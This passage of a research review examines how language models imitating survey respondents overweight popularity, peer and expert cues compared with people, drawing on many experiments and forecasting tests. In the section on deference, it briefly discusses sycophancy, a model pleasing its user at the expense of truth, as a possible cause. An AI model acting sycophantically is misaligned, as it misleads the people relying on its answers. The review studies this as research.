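The gap of more than two to one in the manager scenario is harder to attribute to noise. Random variation in people's scores shouldn't change the average difference between two descriptions, although inattention could shrink it. The models may also have taken the description more literally than people do.

People who thought someone was competent also tended to think them kind and honest, which psychologists call a halo effect. The models kept the three traits more separate, and most gave more weight to kindness than people did. A charity that tested appeals on simulated respondents might overestimate how much it helps to describe its director as caring.

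The models also reacted more than people did to facts unrelated to character. Most of them recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman with the same description.

### Moving towards the opinions of others

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) used other participants' opinions as the cue. It drew on data from an earlier experiment in which 341 people rated how true a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel was, from 0 to 4. They then saw other people's ratings and could change their own. Each participant completed three rounds. Twelve open-weight models repeated the task with personas that described each participant's demographics and personality.

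The measure of social influence is a correlation between two differences:

influence = correlation of (others' average rating − own first rating) with (own second rating − own first rating)

It is high if respondents who start far below the group tend to move up and those who start far above it tend to move down.

| Respondents | Social influence |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.55 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.53 |
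| Llama 3 8B | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.34 |
| **People** | **0.32** |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.02 |

Eleven of the twelve models scored higher than people, eight of them significantly. Qwen3 4B showed no sign of being influenced. In the Gemma and gpt-oss families, larger models were closer to people, but Qwen3 32B was further from them than Qwen3 8B.

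This measure can be positive even when the group has no influence. Suppose someone's settled view is 2 and the group's average is also 2. She answers 3 the first time by accident and 2 the second time. She appears to have moved towards the group, but she would have changed her answer without seeing the group's average. The first rating appears in both differences, so any randomness in it pushes the correlation up. The models ran at a fairly high temperature of 1.2, which may have raised their scores. But human answers are also noisy, so it is unclear how much of the gap this explains.

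The prompt is another possible cause. It included an instruction to give a reason "explaining your update", which implies that the rating should change, whereas the human participants had the option to change theirs. Proma and colleagues found that people changed their ratings less on average than the models did. This fits their conclusion that the models conform more, but the wording of the prompt could also have contributed to the difference.

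Participants then chose whose opinions they wanted to see more of. Compared with human participants, seven of the nine models that completed this step chose people whose views were further from their own. In a simulated social network, such respondents would see more disagreement than real users do. If they also conform more, their opinions could converge too quickly.

### The same starting point for people and models

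The models in that experiment also had to produce their own first ratings from the personas, and these ratings didn't match people's well. The six models that reason before answering disagreed with the statements more than people did, perhaps because two-thirds of the statements were false and the models detected this. A simulated respondent that starts further from the group has more room to move towards it.

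Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, removed this difference. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. The participants read three Reddit comments on each topic and rated their views again, on a five-point scale. Six models then simulated each participant's second rating from a prompt that included the participant's actual first rating, demographics and personality.

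| Model | Average error per person | People's average minus model's average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.90 | 0.12 |

Both columns are in points on the scale. Only Llama's average differed significantly from people's. GPT-5 mini's average was the closest to people's, even though its individual errors were the second largest, because its errors that were too high and too low cancelled out.

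The overall average could also hide over-responsiveness. Some participants read comments that mostly supported the statement, and others read mostly opposing comments. If a model moved too far towards the comments in both groups, the errors could cancel and leave a perfect average. Pohl and colleagues found differences within topics and sets of comments that disappeared in the total, so the second column is weak evidence that the models gave the comments the right weight.

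All six models changed their ratings more often than people did, but usually by less. In a hypothetical example, 3 out of 10 people change their view by 2 points each, while 7 out of 10 simulated respondents change theirs by 1 point. The average changes are nearly the same, at 0.6 and 0.7 points, but a campaign that used the simulation to estimate how many voters it could persuade would get more than twice the true number.

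The models also predicted poorly which comments would persuade people. Participants ranked the three comments by how convincing they were, and the models' rankings had almost no correlation with theirs. Participants disagreed about the comments, while each model tended to rank the same ones highly whatever the persona.

Sometimes a model reacted to wording that had little effect on how much people changed their views. After Gemini read comments on basic income, its support for the policy fell by 0.54 points if the original statement had been in favour and by 0.05 points if it had been against. People's support fell by 0.43 and 0.36 points, respectively.

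When the models also had to guess the participants' first ratings, all six produced second ratings that differed significantly from people's. This suggests that some of the apparent conformity in Proma and colleagues' study could come from unrealistic starting views. Those views probably don't explain all of it, because the models in the UK study still changed their ratings too often when they had the right starting point. Pohl and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rieger and Roesler in which simulated participants adjusted their estimates towards advice far more readily than people did.

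These comments contained arguments, so a respondent whose answers moved towards them may have been responding to the arguments rather than to the number of people who agreed. Separating these two explanations requires a different kind of experiment.

As in the political conjoint experiments, most models responded in the same direction as people where a human comparison was available, but the size of their response was much less reliable. Expert labels produced some of the strongest deference, but there was no human comparison to show how much of it was excessive.

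## Possible causes, and whether the excess is limited to social cues

Models that give popularity too much weight may do the same with every other detail in a prompt. If so, the excess would have little to do with popularity or trust, and one correction might fix all of a simulated panel's effects. If models instead overreact to some details and ignore others, each cue needs its own test. There is evidence for both patterns.

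### A game without crowds or experts

In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) gave 14 models a game in which nobody else's opinion matters. (Cherep also led the work on ABxLab.) Players choose one of several baskets of prizes. They know how many points each kind of prize is worth, but a table hides how many of each kind a basket contains. Players can open cells of the table to reveal these numbers one at a time. Their score is the value of the chosen basket minus a deduction, usually 2 points, for each cell opened. The human results come from an earlier experiment with the same game, which paid participants a cent for every 30 points.

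The researchers tested several nudges, small changes in how a choice is set up that tend to steer people. Some rounds offered a default basket that the player could accept straight away. People ended up with that basket 88% of the time, compared with 51% in rounds without the offer. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini took it every time.

In other rounds, a line of text suggested a random basket and revealed one of its cells for free. People took 35% of the suggestions that came at the start of a round, and at least eight models took significantly more. In some rounds, opening a cell for one kind of prize used up 1 point instead of 3. When that prize wasn't the most valuable one, people still opened one of its cells first 57% of the time, and eight models did so 83% to 100% of the time.

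The models' response to the cheaper cells is the best evidence that the excess isn't limited to social cues. A model could take a default or a suggestion as advice from the game's designer, which would make it a kind of trust cue, but a discount on information isn't a recommendation. The discount is a real benefit, though, so a model that takes it isn't necessarily making a mistake.

Overreacting to a nudge didn't always lower a model's score. The default was a fairly good basket, and accepting it brought nearly all the models up to the human average of 175 points. The suggested baskets were no better than the others, and most models scored lower than people in those rounds.

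Cherep and colleagues tried two common ways to make the models behave more like people. They told the models to reason step by step, and they added 12 games played by people to the prompt as examples. The examples brought the number of cells some models opened closer to the human number, but neither method removed the excess sensitivity to nudges.

Models that reason at length before answering behaved more like people. GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't differ significantly from people on any of the three nudges. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 chose the default basket 99% of the time, but with medium reasoning it chose the default less often than people did, so more reasoning can overshoot the human level. In rounds with a default, medium reasoning also cost over 100 times as much as minimal reasoning.

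None of the models was impersonating anyone, so the study is indirect evidence about simulated respondents. It also suggests that a model's sensitivity can vary between experiments. GPT-5 Mini overreacted to all three nudges, but in the experiment on energy policies it gave peer support slightly less weight than people did. GPT-5 and o3 were close to people in the basket game, but in ABxLab a product's higher rating swayed them far more than it swayed people. The models may have reasoned for different lengths of time in these studies, which could explain some of the inconsistency.

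### Inflated effects and exaggerated groups

Effects are also inflated in simulated psychology experiments on many other topics. In 2024, Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 repeat 154 published experiments. It reproduced about three-quarters of the main effects, but most of its effects were above the original studies' margins of error. It also produced significant effects in about 72% of the cases where the original researchers had found none.

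Low variation in answers could explain part of both results. When answers are nearly identical, effects look larger when measured in standard deviations, and tiny differences become statistically significant.

The Pew Research Center's simulated respondents also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal, according to its September 2026 analysis, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026). A model that always gave a group's most common answer would make both errors. If 55% of one group and 45% of another supported a policy, the simulated figures would be 100% and 0%. If 80% of both groups supported it, both simulated figures would be 100%.

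Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, found a less uniform pattern in three leading models, using ten surveys from the United States and Canada. Depending on the topic, the models either exaggerated the differences between groups or compressed them. They exaggerated differences by education, sex and race on some questions, but erased differences in people's reports of lived experience, such as access to services. Giving every group the survey's average answer would have been more accurate than the models' answers for each group. A correction that shrank all group differences by the same factor would make the compressed ones even less accurate.

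### Why a friendship network counts for so little

The clearest evidence of selective distortion comes from research on misinformation. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, used three surveys with 1,571 participants in total. Participants rated the accuracy of false claims, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and how willing they were to share them. The surveys also covered participants' demographics, attitudes and behaviour, and the people they discussed things with. Choi and colleagues put this information into persona prompts and asked a range of models the same questions.

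They then used a regression to predict the answers from the information in the profiles. The table shows how much of the variation in the answers the regression explained.

| Survey | Belief, people | Belief, simulated | Sharing, people | Sharing, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health, United States | 7% | 83% | 19% | 86% |
| Climate change, United States | 10% | 76% | 21% | 75% |
| Pandemic politics, South Korea | 23% | 74% | 4% | 58% |

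The profiles explained far more of the simulated answers than of the human ones. This comparison overstates the gap for any single model, though, because Choi and colleagues first averaged the simulated answers over all the models but did not average the human answers. Averaging removes much of the randomness in each model's answers.

The researchers left out one kind of information at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. For people, both attitudes and social networks mattered. For simulated respondents, attitudes mattered most, and leaving out the network made little or no difference, even when it came last in the prompt instead of first.

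This need not contradict the finding that most models give peers too much weight when judging energy policies, because the two experiments presented peers very differently. A line such as "70% of your peers support this policy" attaches a single number to one option and makes clear which option it favours. A like count does the same.

A description of a friendship network is part of the respondent's background and isn't attached to any option. It might list several discussion partners, their characteristics and which of them know each other. To use it, a model has to combine these facts and work out what they imply about the respondent's view of, say, vaccines. Choi and colleagues suggest that such relationships are harder for models to use, and that text describes them less often than it describes attitudes.

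A like count can influence a survey answer only if the respondent reads it, whereas a friendship network has already influenced her through years of conversation, whether or not the survey asks about it. The model has only a summary of the network, not the conversations. People also choose friends who resemble them, so part of the link between networks and beliefs may reflect traits that the survey didn't measure.

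If this explanation is right, how a prompt presents information matters more than whether the information is social. A model could ignore a description of five friends who distrust vaccines but overreact to the statement that 80% of a person's friends do. A direct test would give people and models the same facts in both forms.

However, the regression explained only 4% of the variation in people's willingness to share the South Korean claims, which makes it difficult to estimate what share of its predictive power comes from networks.

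### Typical answers

Several causes, possibly in combination, could make simulated respondents overreact to some factors and neglect others. Researchers have measured how little simulated answers vary, and have experimented with the amount of reasoning, social pressure and details that a prompt leaves out. The effects of skimming, textbook theories and trained deference are still largely conjecture.

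The explanation with the most data behind it is that models give the typical answer for a profile. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built personas from 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini answered 15 attitude questions as each persona. The table splits the variation in the answers into the part the persona explains and the remainder, with the total variation among people set to 1. The last two columns are approximations calculated from the published figures.

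| Respondents | Variation explained by the persona | Other variation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

Simulated answers varied less than human ones overall, but the persona explained a much larger share of their variation. Asking the same question again didn't restore the missing variety, because the variation between repeated answers was only 12% of the variation in human answers that the persona doesn't explain.

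Less noise can't be the whole explanation. If a model always gave the average answer of people with the same profile, the persona would explain 0.19 units of variation, as it does for people, and there would be no other variation. Instead, differences between profiles were about 1.8 times as large for Gemini as for people, and about 1.6 times as large for GPT-5 mini (the square roots of 0.62 ÷ 0.19 and 0.47 ÷ 0.19). A model that chose the most common answer for each profile, instead of the average, could exaggerate differences in this way.

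The models also estimated the typical answer imperfectly. Their simulated answers had a correlation of 0.59 (Gemini) and 0.55 (GPT-5 mini) with the estimated average for people with the same profile. Real people's answers had a correlation of only 0.44 with that average, because individuals differ from it. The simulated answers had a correlation of 0.28 (Gemini) and 0.26 (GPT-5 mini) with those of the specific people the models were imitating.

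If models treat cues as they treat personas, a cue that slightly influences people's choices could sway almost every simulated respondent in the same direction. The digital twins that rated news articles fit this prediction, since nearly all of them preferred articles with more likes.

However, low noise doesn't explain why some attributes gain weight and others lose it, as likes and headlines did for the twins.

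Suchecki and Florès also found that the models relied heavily on a few parts of each persona, and that the part closest in meaning to the question tended to dominate. When the researchers withheld the most influential part, the next most influential one took over for 13 of the 15 questions. A like count could similarly dominate a question about sharing an article, because liking and sharing are closely related. This is speculative, since the study varied only the personas and didn't include any options with cues.

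### Reading what people skip

Models may react more strongly than people to social cues because people skim surveys. Someone comparing two posts may read the headlines and never look at the like counts, whereas a model processes every word of the prompt. If this is right, models should overreact most to details that people overlook, and the gap should shrink if people have to pay attention to those details.

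Some results fit this explanation. Like counts influenced people more clearly in Fakey, where the screen showed little else, than in the busier posts used by Zoizner and colleagues. The twins' shift of weight from headlines to likes also fits.

Other results fit less well. In the mock shop ACES, some models often missed the one product with a slightly higher rating, so models don't always use a number that is in the prompt. The misinformation study suggests the same is true of information about networks. Clayton and colleagues found little evidence that inattention explains why people's choices are so inconsistent.

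None of these experiments manipulated attention directly. A simple test would be to ask half of the human participants to type the two like counts before they choose a post. If skimming is the main cause, those participants should respond to likes almost as strongly as models do.

### Theories in the training text

Textbooks, marketing guides and many articles explain that people follow the crowd and trust experts. A model may learn this as a rule and apply it whenever a prompt mentions a crowd or an expert, even where real people barely react. Published experiments may strengthen the rule, because writers repeat striking results much more often than they mention experiments that found no effect.

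The theory predicts that models will overweight factors that people often write about and underweight the rest. Choi and colleagues looked for signs of this in 42,583 written explanations that models gave with their answers. The explanations often mentioned trust in science, politics and social media use, but seldom personal networks. The researchers also searched the training data of OLMo, which is public, and retrieved 187 relevant passages. In these passages, several of the same attitudes and behaviours often appeared together with misinformation.

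They call this evidence exploratory, and it can't establish a cause. A model's written explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. OLMo's training data can also differ from the private data used to train commercial models. People may write about trust in science because it matters, in which case a model would be right to use it, and its only error would be giving it too much weight.

The basket game doesn't help decide whether the excess is limited to social cues. Default effects are among the most famous findings in behavioural science, so a model that overreacts to defaults could be overreacting to cues in general or following a well-known theory. Testing a cue with no research literature would be more informative.

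Training text also can't explain all of these results. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini must both have learned from a great deal of text about social influence, but only one gave too much weight to peers in the energy task. GPT-5's response to defaults changed with the amount of reasoning, even though its training was the same. How a model produces an answer therefore affects how much it uses what it has learned about social influence.

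### Nothing at stake

One theory is that simulated respondents rely on popularity more readily than people do because their answers have no consequences for them. A model that supports a carbon capture project, for example, will never have to live next to it. People may be more cautious because they have suffered from their own bad decisions. They have also disagreed with friends without serious harm, so they may feel less need to follow popular opinion.

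But people who fill in a survey also have very little at stake, because the project is invented. The lack of consequences can explain a gap only if people answer out of habits formed where consequences were real. Stakes can also make people either more or less responsive to social cues. The risk of a bad purchase should make someone less willing to rely on a crowd, while the risk of annoying colleagues should make her more willing to agree with them.

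Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tested the effect of social stakes with a question that has no right answer. A model played one of 20 people in a meeting who had to vote on whether to display a banana or an apple. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and described other participants as preferring the alternative. They then added a sentence about the situation and measured how often the model switched. They ran each version 120 times and reversed the fruits to cancel out any general bias toward one fruit.

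| Added information | Models that conformed more, out of six |
|---|---|
| Everyone will see how you voted | 4 |
| The vote will affect your later evaluation | 5 |
| You will keep working with the same people | 4 |
| The others know more about the room | 5 |

The first three additions concern fitting in, and the last gives the model a reason to think the others are right. Llama 3.1 8B didn't respond to any of the additions. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to a public vote but conformed much more when the vote affected its evaluation. Llama 3.1 70B already followed the group every time when the vote was public, so the prospect of working together again couldn't raise its rate of conformity.

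A sentence in the prompt is therefore enough to make a model act as if it had a reputation. In a simulated survey, a persona prompt that mentions a close-knit workplace or watchful neighbours might increase conformity, even if the survey is anonymous.

Bito and colleagues had no human participants, so their results can't show whether the models conformed more than people would. They also tested only the risk of standing out. Models might follow the crowd less if a prompt stated the consequences of a bad choice, but that is still conjecture. The basket game suggests that this wouldn't be enough by itself, because many models followed the nudges there even though unnecessary cells lowered their scores.

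### Deference to experts and users

After learning from a large body of text, most chatbots go through further training in which people rate their answers. This may teach them to defer, because raters tend to like answers that agree with them and developers have good reason to want a model that respects medical authorities. A simulated respondent built on such a model might also defer, even when its persona is someone who distrusts doctors.

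In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, an earlier version of the basket-game study, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) suggested that sycophancy might be one cause. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of the truth. The researchers didn't test this idea, and in 2026 they distinguished more clearly between sycophancy, where a model gives in to an opinion the user has expressed, and their own experiment, where the nudges were part of the game. Sycophancy and sensitivity to nudges could still both come from a tendency to treat anything in a prompt as an instruction.

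Deference to authority learned in training would explain why nine mistaken experts misled models much more than nine mistaken friends did. It does not explain the response to like counts well, because likes come from strangers with no authority. The digital twins overreacted strongly to likes but, on average, not to trusted sources. If deference were the main cause, they should have overreacted more to trusted sources than to likes.

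The best test of whether training on human ratings causes the excess would compare the same model before and after that training. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) cites some evidence that sycophancy and a lack of variety are less severe before this training. Suchecki and Florès also cite research in which training on human ratings reduced the variety of a model's answers, but they don't claim that such training caused the low variation in their own study. Neither finding shows that this training makes models overreact to popularity or trust cues.

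### Facts that the prompt leaves out

A prompt never describes a situation completely, so a model fills in the rest. If a post has 1,200 likes, the model may infer that it is also well written, because popular posts often are. The effect of the like count then includes the effect of better writing, which was not in the prompt.

Suppose that 60% of people would read a well-written post and 30% would read a dull one, and that a high like count adds 3 points in either case. An experiment that gives the same post different like counts would find an effect of 3 points. Now suppose that a model has learned that 80% of posts with 1,200 likes are well written, compared with 30% of posts with 9 likes:

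1,200 likes: 0.8 × 63% + 0.2 × 33% = 57%

9 likes: 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 30% = 39%

The simulated effect is 18 points, of which 15 come from the imagined difference in quality. Statisticians call this problem confounding, and random assignment is supposed to remove it.

People can also infer quality from likes, which is one of the two main reasons they follow popularity cues. The model's inference is therefore an error only if it infers more from likes than people do. This may be more likely if the prompt has only a headline and a few labels, while people see a post with a picture and a layout.

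Confounding isn't limited to popularity cues. George Gui and Olivier Toubia described the problem in 2023, and Lin and colleagues report signs of it in simulated economics experiments in which GPT-4o mini wasn't told the experimental design. For example, if a prompt raises the price of a cola from $1 to $3, a model may simulate a purchase at an airport kiosk instead of a supermarket. The simulated customer would then accept the higher price more readily than a real customer whose supermarket had raised its price. Confounding can therefore make a simulated effect too small as well as too large.

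Lin and colleagues study a stranger version of the problem, in which the cue changes the imagined person. In a real experiment, reading a different message can't change a participant's race or where she grew up. A model, however, works out who the respondent is from everything in the prompt, including the message. The difference is visible in how each experiment averages over *x*, the traits that the persona doesn't specify:

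real experiment: average answer to cue *a* = Σ (answer given *a* and *x*) × *P*(*x*)

simulation: average answer to cue *a* = Σ (answer given *a* and *x*) × *P*(*x* | *a*)

The real experiment has the same mixture of people in both groups, but in the simulation the mixture can depend on the cue. When it does, part of the apparent effect comes from comparing different people.

To test for this, Lin and colleagues gave models a persona with only an age and a sex. They then added one of two leading statements, each favouring a different answer to a political survey question. In separate copies of the conversation, they asked about things such as the respondent's race, citizenship and political party. They compared the answers using total variation distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For example, if 50% of respondents were Republicans after one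 statement and 30% after the other, and everyone else was a Democrat, the distance would be 0.2.

Most of the models substantially changed who the respondent was. The researchers found the same problem when simulated users talked to a chatbot that either praised or criticized a book or film, although its size varied greatly between models. Two small models hardly shifted in the conversations about films.

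A shift in reported race or citizenship is stronger evidence of error than a shift in party or ideology, because a leading statement could make a real person describe her politics a little differently. Small samples push the measured distance above zero even when nothing has changed.

The researchers then tried to keep the imagined person fixed. After each round, they asked the simulated users for more details about themselves, drew one set of details at random for each persona, and gave the same set to both versions in the next round. In the survey, the shift eventually shrank, and the estimated effects changed before settling. This suggests that the imagined differences had distorted the original estimates.

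Region, income, education and marital status did little to reduce the shift and made it larger in several models. Answers to questions closely related to the topic worked better. Typical persona prompts may therefore do little to reduce the shift, because they consist mostly of general demographics. But adding more details is also risky, because a single detail can dominate a model's choices, as trust in experts did in ABxLab.

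Lin and colleagues' experiments show that one line of a prompt can change the imagined respondent, but they didn't test like counts, endorsements or shares of friends, so they don't show that this causes the excess response to popularity. Researchers could test this by telling both people and models that a computer had assigned the like counts at random, so the counts would contain no information about quality. If the effect of the counts then fell much more in the models than in people, unstated assumptions about quality would probably explain much of the difference.

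## What the excess does to forecasts from simulated audiences

Companies usually survey a simulated audience to help them choose something, such as a headline or a package design. If the panel gives likes too much weight, the error matters only when it changes the choice.

### How one wrong weight picks the wrong post

Suppose an editor can promote one of two posts. Post A has better content, which adds 0.6 to its utility in a logit model. Post B has more likes, which add 0.3 for people and 1.0 for a simulated panel. The share who choose post A is

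people: 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−(0.6 − 0.3))] = 57%

simulated panel: 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−(0.6 − 1.0))] = 40%

The simulated panel weights content exactly as people do, but it picks the wrong post because it gives too much weight to popularity and trust cues. If it exaggerated the effects of content and cues alike by a factor of three, it would pick the right post, because their relative weights would still match people's.

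| Respondents | Value of A's content | Value of B's likes | A's advantage | Choose A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 57% |
| Panel that overweights likes | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 40% |
| Panel that triples every weight | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 71% |

With the weights in the second row, the panel is wrong whenever A's content advantage is between 0.3 and 1.0. Below 0.3, people and the panel both prefer the popular post, and above 1.0, both prefer A. The digital twins that rated news articles made this kind of mistake when they preferred a duller headline with 2,000 likes to a more entertaining one with 20.

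On a real feed, good posts often also have more likes. If post A had both advantages, 71% of people and 83% of the panel would choose it, so the panel would be right about which post most people prefer. A company that checked its panel only on such cases might conclude that the panel works, and then get a wrong answer about a good new post with no likes.

Uniform inflation keeps the order of the options, but it can still lead to a bad decision. Suppose a shop has 10,000 visitors a month, earns $5 per sale and could display a safety certificate for $1,500 a month. If the certificate persuades an extra 1% of visitors to buy, it brings in $500. If a simulated panel's forecast is an extra 4%, the expected gain is $2,000, and a shop that buys the certificate on that basis loses $1,000 a month.

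Simulated effects are often too large overall. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* reports that GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects in 70 American survey experiments, even though it predicted the results well. This looks more like the third row of the table than the second. In the energy task, though, most models overweighted peer support relative to everything else.

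### When simulated people react to one another

To forecast how far something will spread, a simulation also has to let people see one another's reactions. Small errors can then grow.

Suppose everyone in a network has ten friends, and a company gives a new app to 1% of the people at random. Someone with an adoption threshold of 20% adopts once two friends have the app, and only 0.4% of people have that many. Someone with a threshold of 10% needs one, and 9.6% of people have at least one. Halving everyone's threshold makes more than 20 times as many people ready to adopt in the first round. Each new adopter then counts toward their own friends' thresholds.

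Hitz and colleagues simulated this process with the thresholds from their choice experiments on energy policies and messaging apps. They used 18 real friendship networks from a survey of American school students in 1994–95, ranging from 25 to 1,877 students. In each simulation, 1% of the nodes adopted at the start. Some nodes had thresholds estimated from a language model, and the rest had thresholds estimated from people. A node adopted once at least one of its friends had adopted and the share of its friends who had adopted reached its threshold. The simulation ended when no more nodes adopted.

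With 20% GPT-3.5 nodes and randomly chosen starting nodes, support for energy policies was 1.14 times as high as in an all-human network, and adoption of messaging apps was 2.22 times as high. Adoption rose further as the share of model-driven nodes increased. A simulated audience has no human nodes, so its forecast would probably be off by more than this.

The larger multiplier for apps makes sense because peers could change far more of people's decisions about apps than about policies. Both multipliers reflect excess weight on peers and any greater initial liking for the policy or app, since both lower the threshold.

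The multipliers also depend on strong assumptions. The networks are fixed, whereas real people make and lose friends, sometimes because of the opinions that are spreading. An endorsement counts the same whether it comes from a person or a model. If people recognized artificial accounts and discounted their endorsements, a mixed network would amplify adoption less. Hitz and colleagues assigned the thresholds at random, although friends tend to resemble each other.

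Another assumption is that only the percentage of adopting friends matters. Baumann and Starnini (2026) tested this in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* by having the small model Mistral 7B decide whether to share political posts. When 2 of its 10 contacts had shared a post, the model shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the rate was 20% to 94%, depending on the post.

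Baumann and Starnini then used an average response that ignored the number of contacts to predict how posts would spread. For three of the four posts, the prediction underestimated how many initial sharers it took to set off a large cascade. For a post on gun rights in a sparse network, it missed a large cascade. A simulation that uses only percentages can therefore overestimate or underestimate spread. The study had no human participants, so it is unclear whether people respond to the number of contacts in the same way.

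Luck also matters more when respondents copy each other. In the simulated music charts, Hashemi and colleagues compared two predictors of a song's later success, its share of the first 30 listeners' recommendations and its appeal to listeners who saw no counts. The early recommendations predicted success better for all 13 models when popular songs were at the top, and for 12 of them when the order was random. Among people, they predicted it better only when popular songs were at the top.

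A single run of such a simulation is a poor forecast of which song will win. Several runs show how much the winner depends on luck, but they may exaggerate luck's role. On average, results varied between runs more than twice as much for models that don't reason before answering as for people. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people when titles were sorted by popularity, though not when the order was random.

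### Headlines tested on real readers

The best tests of simulated audiences against real behaviour use the archive of Upworthy. From 2013 to 2015, the website showed different versions of its headlines to random groups of readers and recorded how many people clicked on each.

*Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) used 190 of these tests that had a clear winner. Two models rated how likely a reader was to click on each headline, either as a panel of ten demographic personas or as a generic reader. Each headline received 30 ratings from the panel and 30 from the generic reader.

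| Model | Panel picked the winner | Generic reader picked the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39.1% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0% | 61.7% |

Adding the personas made the predictions worse. An editor who always used the panel's favourite headline would have gained 46–47% of the difference in click rate between the worst and best headlines, compared with 59–65% for the generic reader's favourite. Upworthy's random assignment was faulty for part of 2013 and early 2014, but the generic reader still picked more winners when Maiorano excluded that period. The result may be specific to these ten personas, and the panel did better than the generic reader in a less controlled comparison on Reddit posts.

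Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used 2,892 pairs of Upworthy headlines with clearly different click rates. The headlines in each pair were for the same article and appeared with the same image. The two classifiers in the table are simple statistical models trained on earlier Upworthy tests.

| Method | Picked the winner |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
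| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click on | 53.7% |
| Classifier based on words and word pairs | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked which headline got more clicks | 72.1% |
| Classifier based on numerical summaries of each headline's meaning | about 75% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on earlier click records | 86.5% |

The small Qwen model did little better than guessing, and even Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, did slightly worse than the better classifier. The last row shows that much better predictions were possible from the headlines.

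Question marks were one source of error. In the real tests, a headline with a question mark usually did worse than one without. Qwen tended to prefer the questions, and Opus 5.5 avoided them less than half as strongly as the readers did. In one pair about Batman's mental health, both models picked a headline that ended in a question, which had a click rate of 0.27%, compared with 1.20% for the other.

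Simple methods also did well in a test with individual reactions. Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, had 27 models imitate 1,511 Serbian participants who had reacted to 56 social media posts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.29 at predicting likes and dislikes. A conventional text classifier scored 0.36, but it had learned from real reactions, which the models did not see.

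The headline errors were errors in judging content. The models compared headlines without like counts or endorsements, so giving less weight to popularity would not have corrected any of their predictions. The panel in the two-post example judged content perfectly, but in practice a simulated panel might misjudge both content and social cues, and the two errors could add up or cancel out.

### Forecasts without simulated people

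For field experiments on vaccination, an even simpler baseline is to predict that nothing works. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) simulated participants in two trials that had promoted COVID-19 vaccination in Sweden and rural Ghana. In the Swedish data they held out for testing, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models that had learned from related trials and surveys predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

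Across the five Swedish treatments, the typical error of these models was between 8 and 19 points. Predicting no effect for any treatment gave an error of 2.3 points. GPT-4o came close on the payment, with 4.2 points, but its training text may have included the published result. The treatments were payments and messages, so these errors are also weak evidence about popularity or trust cues.

Models can forecast much better when they don't have to imitate anyone. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the advance plans of economics studies and asked how large the effects would be. For 862 results from 21 recent papers, GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021 squared standard deviations, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

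Vivalt's forecasts and the vaccination simulations used different models and studies, so comparing them doesn't prove that impersonation causes the errors. But Jung and An's headline tests also suggest that it does. The several models they tested were less accurate when they answered as a reader than when they predicted which headline had received more clicks.

One plausible reason is that a forecaster can take into account that most treatments have small effects, whereas a simulated participant reacts only to the treatment it is shown. If so, a company might predict the effect of a best-seller badge better by asking the model for a forecast than by simulating a thousand shoppers. None of these studies tested this on popularity or trust cues.

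### News posted by a celebrity

Some simulations make predictions about social cues that nobody has yet tested on people. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, simulated 13,835 users of Twitter/X with GPT-4o mini to find ways to interest people in reliable news. Each simulated user saw 40 posts per round for 20 rounds and could like, comment, repost or follow.

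In one condition, every feed contained two news posts from established outlets. Another condition showed the same posts in the same positions but under the name of a celebrity with a verified account. The celebrity's name raised the average number of reactions to news from 0.227 to 0.347 per round, an increase of 53%.

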